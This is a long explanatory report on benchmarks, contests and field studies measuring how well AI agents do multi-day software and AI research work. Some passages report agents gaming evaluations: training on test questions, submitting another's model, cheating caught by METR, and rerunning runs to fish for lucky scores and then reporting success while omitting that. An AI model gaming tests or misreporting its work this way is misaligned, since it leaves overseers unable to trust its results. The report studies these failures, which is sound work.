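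Any one model's horizon is much less certain. Most of METR's alternative analyses give Opus 4.6 a horizon of between five and ten hours, below the published 12, though counting failed human attempts would raise the figure. It is safe to conclude that Opus 4.6 could do much longer tasks than GPT-4, whose horizon was a few minutes. But a 20% difference between two models released in the same month is almost no evidence that one can do longer tasks than the other.

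The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is real, but probably smaller than the published figures for Opus 4.6 suggest. Before rounding, those figures differ by a factor of about 10, compared with four to six for earlier models. After METR corrects for noise, the factor falls to between five and six for all four curves where it gives both horizons. Most of the apparent widening therefore probably came from the choice of curve and errors in the human times.

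## Research engineering contests against human experts

In a contest, researchers give people and agents the same problem and the same number of hours, then compare their scores. Unlike a time horizon, this doesn't require an estimate of how long the task takes people. In the best-known contest, RE-Bench, agents scored higher over two hours, while experts scored higher over 32 hours. The 32-hour result is weaker evidence that people are better at long projects than it seems, because no expert worked for 32 hours.

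### Seven problems and 61 experts

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Bench*, set seven open-ended machine-learning problems, which they call environments. Each has a starting solution that works badly and a strong reference solution for comparison. The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If a model starts at 40% accuracy and the reference solution reaches 80%, an expert who raises it to 60% scores 0.5. An expert who raises it to 90% beats the reference and scores 1.25.

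In the Optimize LLM Foundry environment, contestants get a script that fine-tunes a language model and have to make it run faster without changing what it does. The original script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 94. Contestants can time each new version to measure their progress.

In the Scaling Law Experiment, contestants use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. They don't see their score, so they have to judge whether the evidence supports their prediction. This is closer to ordinary research, where the large run may be too expensive to try more than once.

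The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero, meaning they produced a measurable improvement, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

Given eight hours, an agent can make four separate two-hour attempts instead of a single eight-hour attempt, then submit the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts.

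Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on a quarter of its two-hour attempts and 0.2 on the rest. A single attempt scores 0.35 on average. With four attempts, the chance of at least one 0.8 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and the expected best score rises to 0.61. With 16 attempts, which take 32 hours, the expected best score is 0.79. More attempts would barely help, because the agent never scores above 0.8. To do better, it would have to build on an earlier attempt, but each new attempt starts from scratch.

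Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. This is easy for the fine-tuning script because anyone can time it. On the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't pick its best attempt, so Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the average of all attempts for that environment and the best of 16 for the others.

### The 2024 result

In METR's 2024 RE-Bench paper, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per environment. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

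The 32 human hours were four separate eight-hour attempts, with only the best one counted. Most of the experts made only one attempt, so the four were usually by different people. They worked independently, so they couldn't build on each other's findings the way one person can build on her own over four days.

The 32-hour result mainly reflects how much experts' attempts vary. If each attempt has a 24% chance of reaching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of four reaches it is 67%, though this figure is rough because some environments were harder than others. Choosing the best of several attempts helped the experts more than the agents, whose top scores were lower. But to get that benefit, a company would have to hire four contractors and use only one of their solutions, and people don't usually run four-day projects that way.

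The change between two and eight hours is better evidence that people gain from working longer, because the experts were continuing the same attempt. The 2024 result showed that experts overtook agents over a single working day, but it did not establish what would happen over a week.

### RE-Bench scores in 2025 and 2026

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists how often each model's runs reached the pass mark in METR's time-horizon data. The pass mark was originally the average human score after about eight hours. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, passed 7% of its runs. GPT-5 passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%.

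Not every leading model improved so quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex, released at about the same time as Opus 4.6, passed only 25%. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may have lowered some of these figures. Even so, RE-Bench seems to have suited Opus 4.6 unusually well. Its effect on that model's time horizon also suggests this.

Google DeepMind uses best-of-k scoring and gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 attempts of two hours each on five of the seven environments, leaving out two that need internet access. The model averaged 1.04, slightly better than the reference solutions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). In METR's data, the same model passed 35% of its runs. These results are compatible because an agent with a 35% chance of passing each attempt would almost certainly pass at least once in 16 if the attempts were independent. Extra attempts help less than this in practice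 because an agent's results tend to repeat, but a best-of-16 score is still a poor guide to how a single run is likely to go.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the average to 1.27 in a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. On Optimize LLM Foundry it cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half that of the reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, but the lead is much smaller in seconds saved, at 253 against 206 for the reference solution. One very high score can also lift the average well above the other scores. If the average covers the same five environments and this one counts as 2, the other four average about 1.09.

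By early 2026, RE-Bench no longer separated the best agents from an expert with one working day. It can't show whether they match an expert with a week, because the human data stop at eight hours. In Google DeepMind's test, the agents' 32 hours were made up of two-hour attempts, so even the newer scores don't show what an agent can do with four working days of continuous work.

Google DeepMind did not conclude from a score above 1 that its models could do a researcher's job. A model reaches its threshold for automation only if it can fully take over the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google DeepMind treats RE-Bench as a narrow sample of that work, so a low score is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, covers a cheaper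 model and gives no RE-Bench score. It concludes that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research workflow without human help.

### Rebuilding a research paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a contest from OpenAI, covers more of that workflow and gave people more time. It uses 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. Contestants must reproduce a paper's experiments from scratch without looking at the original code, and their submission must include a script that runs everything on a fresh machine. Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper would take an expert at least several days.

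They worked with one of each paper's authors to break the job into small requirements, 8,316 across all 20 papers. A requirement might be that the code implements a certain method, that an experiment has run, or that its outcome matches the paper. Each is either met or not, and the final score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a language model did most of the grading. In a separate test, it agreed with human graders on about 83% of requirements.

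For the human baseline, eight people who had or were working toward a machine learning PhD attempted four of the papers, with three people working independently on each. After a week, Starace and colleagues let only the person with the best result on each paper continue, part-time, for up to three more weeks. On the three papers with full results, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%.

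o1 was ahead at first. Its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Across all 20 papers, extending o1's limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. PaperBench therefore provides what RE-Bench's 32-hour comparison lacks, which is individual people who kept improving the same piece of work over several days.

The comparison favored the human experts in two ways, however. Their score came from the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average of three runs. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. But their 48 hours included time when experiments ran overnight without them, so they worked for less time than that.

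Some of o1's trouble also came from its scaffold. In the standard setup, most models often stopped early and reported that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the model to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Because o1 is two years old, its plateau after an hour is poor evidence about agents in late 2026.

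### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can do post-training, a job that AI companies do themselves. A newly trained language model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions, and post-training is the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. Each agent gets one of four small models that have not been post-trained, a single powerful graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. This makes 28 combinations of model and benchmark. The agent gets no training data or starter code, but it can search the internet.

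In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a model's ability to write short Python programs. It collected about 203,000 training examples and started a training run that would have taken almost 15 hours. The run timed out after nearly six, 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and reached 28.7% on the benchmark. With less than an hour left, it trained again on 30,000 examples and finished at 37.3%, up from zero at the start. A careful engineer would have checked the speed of the first run within minutes, but the agent recovered from the mistake and was still improving its result in the tenth hour. On PaperBench, o1 had made little progress after the first hour.

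In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all combinations. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. The versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

That last figure is only a loose comparison with humans. The developers had expert teams and thousands of hours of processor time, and wanted models that were good at many things. The agents had ten hours but could focus entirely on one benchmark, which sometimes let them win. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% at function calling, turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that such a win doesn't amount to building a better general assistant.

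The average weights each benchmark by 1 divided by the gap between the official and untrained models' scores. Competition mathematics, where official post-training adds 27.5 points, therefore counts about three times as much as function calling, where it adds 83.5. This lowers the agents' averages, because the agents gained most on function calling.

Scores were much higher by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has results for newer agents on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, whose untrained version averages 4.5:

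| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Medical advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Python programming | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

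GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained and official models. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% in March, but that figure was an average over four models, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Both newer agents were still far behind in competition mathematics and creative writing. Creative writing has no answer key, so an agent has to find or create good examples and decide for itself what makes them good.

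Sol's score may be inflated, since METR often caught it cheating. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions and submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that fails gets the untrained model's score, but any cheating the check misses still counts toward the agent's score.

### Discovering a new method

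Agents can succeed in PostTrainBench by using published techniques. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether they can invent a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which each had 3,000 hours of processor time, 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance. The agents had no internet access and had to develop a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

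Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, Sol achieved 15%, and most of that seems to have come from copying methods already available to it. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and had noted in their logs that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. This is best-of-k selection among runs that differ only by noise, so the best score is not evidence of how well the method works. Because the reports are misleading, a person has to check all of the work before using any of it.

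This comparison with human experts is harder on the agents than it first appears, because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded, and many research ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match SDPO. The result is also based on a single paper.

That objection doesn't apply to Epoch's follow-up tests, in which the agents could start from a method known to work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and both appeared to have learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full paper. None of the three models matched the published result, so Owen and Bye concluded that agents have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

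## Trials and field data on developers who use AI tools

Most companies use agents to help the engineers they already employ, and contest scores don't show how much time this saves. In the best-known trial, from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Later data suggest that AI now saves time. Studies of working developers in 2026 found large increases in the code they wrote but much smaller increases in the software they finished.

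### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

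Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

Setting the task list in advance avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or completed changes. A developer who writes more verbose code or splits the same work into smaller changes scores higher on those counts without achieving more.

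On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they used no generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted each change for the project's usual review, made any corrections the reviewer wanted, and reported how long they had worked. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

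### From task times to 19 percent

The trial's main result is the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A positive S means that people took longer with AI. A simple comparison of the averages gives 34%, but by chance the AI tasks were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other group. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that takes the forecast into account:

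log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. ε covers everything else that affects the time. β measures the effect of AI on tasks of the same expected length, and S equals e^β − 1. The fitted β is about 0.17, which makes S 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

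The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial they believed it had shortened them by 20%, an error of about 39 percentage points. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and misjudged only the effect of AI.

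### Why AI cost them time

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI. Using AI was optional, so the slowdown would have been close to zero if developers had noticed that it was wasting their time and stopped using it. Developers who thought it was helping had no reason to stop.

The developers' expertise was another cause. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and several said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work. One estimated that AI had saved him three hours on a version-control feature that was new to him.

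The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line it wrote. In the recordings that METR analyzed, when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The other two causes of the slowdown were the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors rely on.

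Becker and colleagues found evidence against several simpler explanations for the slowdown. Most developers used models that were then at the frontier. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Timing tasks from the screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports gave almost the same result.

It is less clear whether practice would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. The slowdown also didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience saved time, but one person is too few to show that experience was the reason. With only 246 tasks, all subgroup comparisons are tentative.

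### A participant's account

One participant was the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He had little earlier experience with agents. He spent about a month of weekends on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. In one of those nine, he expected to find out why some tests ran slowly in 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours. Writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the one hour he expected.

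The agent repeatedly failed to match the style of the existing tests, although the neighboring folders were full of examples, so the developer had to check each new test and refine his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again, and he would have to restart the session. Another model repeatedly added a constant that doesn't exist in the official web standard, and responded with justifications when he objected.

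He still found some of this more engaging than working alone, because getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game. Looking back, he wasn't surprised that AI had slowed him down while seeming to speed him up. On the tasks without AI, he had just written code he knew well. He also warned against reading much into single tasks, since his estimates had been too high on some and too low on others, both with and without AI.

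### What the 2025 result covers

The trial measured people working with AI assistance, and METR separately tested agents working alone on similar projects. The trial is also weak evidence about multi-day work, because its tasks averaged two hours. Someone on a week-long project has to work out how to divide it up, and these developers had done that before timing began.

A task that takes a maintainer two hours can take someone new to the project much longer. If the developers in the trial were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as METR's own maintainers were, a newcomer would have needed 10 to 36 hours for a typical task. It isn't surprising that the best models of early 2025, with 50% horizons of about an hour, were little help on such tasks.

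### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust the second trial's results.

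METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the new developers, with an interval from −15% to +9%. These numbers are changes in working time, so a minus sign means that people finished sooner, although "negative speedup" sounds like a slowdown. This reading follows from the same passage, which gives the 2025 result of tasks taking 19% longer an interval of +2% to +39%. METR also introduces the 2026 numbers as evidence for speedup. Some accounts of the first trial reversed the signs, which probably added to the confusion.

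| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The new developers worked on more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the first trial's findings suggest AI would help more. Their estimated time saving was smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

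### Who refused to work without AI

METR distrusts these figures mainly because developers' enthusiasm for AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but would take him 20.

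For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes each and makes no difference to the other seven. With AI, the work takes 14.6 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looked faster than it was. Agents made the timing less reliable, since many developers worked on something else while an agent ran. The lower pay probably made people more selective.

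TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to check whether AI helped more on the tasks where developers expected it to help most. The estimated speedup was 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. This fits METR's argument, because developers held back the kind of tasks on which AI seems to help more. But 12% is a modest gain for tasks on which developers expected a large one.

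METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup for these developers, and only very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration". Some speedup is plausible, given how much agents improved during 2025. People's refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI helped them, and 69% of them kept using Cursor afterwards.

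### Felt speed in 2026

Self-reported gains have grown much larger since then. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question's wording.

AI can speed up tasks by more than it increases the value of people's work, because it also changes which tasks they choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they would probably have skipped the dashboard, and the project may hardly need it.

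Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so the sample leaned towards people willing to answer a long survey about AI.

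Another approach is to estimate from records of agents' work how long a person would have taken. METR (2026) tried this with seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that they completed tasks with Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since people don't use agents for everything. If someone does four hours of a 40-hour week's work ten times as fast, the week's work takes only 9% less time.

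In its November 2026 comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, METR gave everyone AI, which avoided the problem of developers refusing to work without it. METR also set the task itself, so nobody could hold back the best tasks. But because no group worked without AI, the experiment can't update the earlier estimate of a 19% slowdown.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company data cover more people and longer periods than the trials, but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the product per engineer within a year.

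The company reached its goal in the tenth month. He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusting for changes among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while those co-workers go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.1, an increase of about 36%.

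Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. With the strictest adjustment for changes that affected everyone in the same month, it reached 1.5 times its earlier level, and it doubled only after about nine months of use. The METR trial ended too early to detect a gain this slow. However, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of the better models released during the same months.

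The additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, even though a target for the number of pull requests encourages people to split their work into smaller ones. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the increase.

The gains were concentrated in code the company had started since 2022, with almost none in its oldest projects. That agrees with the 2025 trial, where developers on large, mature projects got no benefit. It also suggests that engineers who maintain old systems can get very different results from their company's average.

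As engineers produced more code, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviews soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of merged changes that engineers later had to undo or fix did not rise. This suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but design problems may take longer than a few months to appear.

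The company is probably a favorable case because it put no limit on AI spending and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The method controls for lasting differences between developers, but it would not correct for someone starting to use AI heavily just as a busy project began.

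### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how far the gains from AI tools extended beyond merged pull requests, which are only part of a product. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with current developers who appeared not to use AI would have been less reliable, because many of them use it privately.

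The estimates cover three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on their own until a task is done. The increases below are for someone who adopted all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
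| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits increased by 180%, their headline result, but releases increased by 30%. They attribute the difference to a chain of production in which people still do some of the work at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other.

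For a single stage where the two count equally, this elasticity gives:

output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort spent reviewing and preparing it, both equal to 1 at the start. If AI doubles C and H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, output can't rise by more than 26%. For output to rise further, people have to spend more time on the later stages, or AI has to take over some of that work.

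Counting releases could understate the benefit, since each release may contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The extra apps may be of low quality, or users may not have found them yet. Neither these marketplaces nor GitHub's public projects include the software that many companies build for themselves.

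Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have data from 718 firms that use the same system for tracking their engineers' work. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These averages include everyone at a firm, even people who rarely use AI, which helps explain why they are much lower than the figures for individual adopters.

Chen and Stratton also counted the tasks and "epics" (whole projects or features) that firms completed. Completed epics are the closest measure in these studies to multi-day projects. Neither count rose significantly with the use of agents up to March 2026, and the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. The tasks didn't appear to be getting larger either. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

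## AI work judged by the people who would use it

Reviewers often send back code that works, as the maintainer of the fictional search engine did on day six, and they do so more often when an AI wrote the code. In METR's largest study of this, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

A software test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. It will catch a function that returns the wrong number, but it can't easily show whether the function repeats one the project already has, or whether a stranger could understand it in two years. These problems matter a great deal in a project with hundreds of contributors, where someone will have to change the code later, but hardly at all in a script that one person will run once.

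Automatic scoring can also be too harsh. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail them.

### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two projects in the 2025 developer trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, 1.3 hours on average. Claude worked alone in a basic scaffold. METR scored the model's code with the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, which the model never saw.

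The agent passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points, which is close to the rate expected from its one-hour time horizon. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, each for a different issue, to judge whether the project could merge them without substantial further work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
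|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults, and three of the 15 had all five. Except for errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. The comparison is rough because only four submissions passed, but it suggests that test results were a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

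One task was to cut text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several code points counts as one. The maintainer's solution counted the characters with an existing function. The agent wrote its own helper function instead and added three input checks that the maintainer's version doesn't have. Code like this can give the right answer and still leave the project with more code to maintain.

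METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for submissions that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. The maintainers had taken 78 minutes on average to write the code from scratch, so even a submission that failed the tests might have saved them half an hour. But the staff made these estimates with the finished human solution to compare against, whereas a maintainer would first have had to find the faults. In the developer trial, which included the same two projects, the AI tools then available saved no time.

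Both projects are mature and have high standards for documentation and testing. The agent would probably have looked better on a small internal tool, where lower standards can be enough. On the other hand, METR chose issues for which the maintainers had written good tests, and those issues may be clearer than the usual request.

### A second study, with a control group

METR (2026) published a larger study in March, this time with real maintainers as reviewers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent succeeds on an issue if its change passes a set of tests. AI companies have often quoted their models' scores on this benchmark.

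Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the issues. Five models wrote them, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were failing good work, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 issues.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. As a control, it included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

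METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but that the maintainers would have merged only about 21% of the attempts. On these figures, the maintainers would have rejected about six in ten of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment divides the 21% by 0.68, which raises it to 31% and lowers the share of passing changes rejected to a little under half.

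Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers would have merged barely more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models at the time.

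It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts is growing. METR estimates that it grew by 9.6 percentage points a year. When METR counts only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a growing gap.

These jobs were also small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the August 2025 study. A week's work usually involves far more code than either, which gives a reviewer more to object to. But the two studies can't show how quickly acceptance falls as jobs get larger, because METR told the maintainers in the later study to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier one.

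### Mergeability as a benchmark

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent results come from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the company's first benchmark of mergeable code in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. An agent gets the project's code and a single issue, and works alone. Hidden tests and a list of criteria from the maintainer then determine the grade, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes a later version of the benchmark. The criteria include whether the change breaks anything that used to work and whether it follows the project's conventions.

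Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files. It also puts more weight on requirements that the request doesn't state. For instance, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighboring part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the bug described does what the user asked but leaves the program broken.

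Most coding benchmarks leave the agent much less to infer. Cognition gives the example of a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster version of a tool for comparing networks. The instructions name the exact version to match, list the features to leave out and require a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. The task takes a lot of skill, but the agent doesn't have to work out what the user wants.

FrontierCode scores a change zero if it fails any blocking criterion, and otherwise gives partial credit according to how many of the weighted criteria it meets. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 45% of the model's changes. The model could have cleared the blocking criteria on half the tasks and earned 90% of the credit on those, or cleared them on three quarters of the tasks and earned 60%.

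| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

On version 1.1, only about ten points separated these six models. On version 2.0, the top two lost about ten points each, while the others lost roughly twice that or more. Tasks with larger changes and unstated requirements therefore seem to separate the leading models from the rest better than the older tasks did. Cognition changed several things at once, so the scores don't show which change mattered most.

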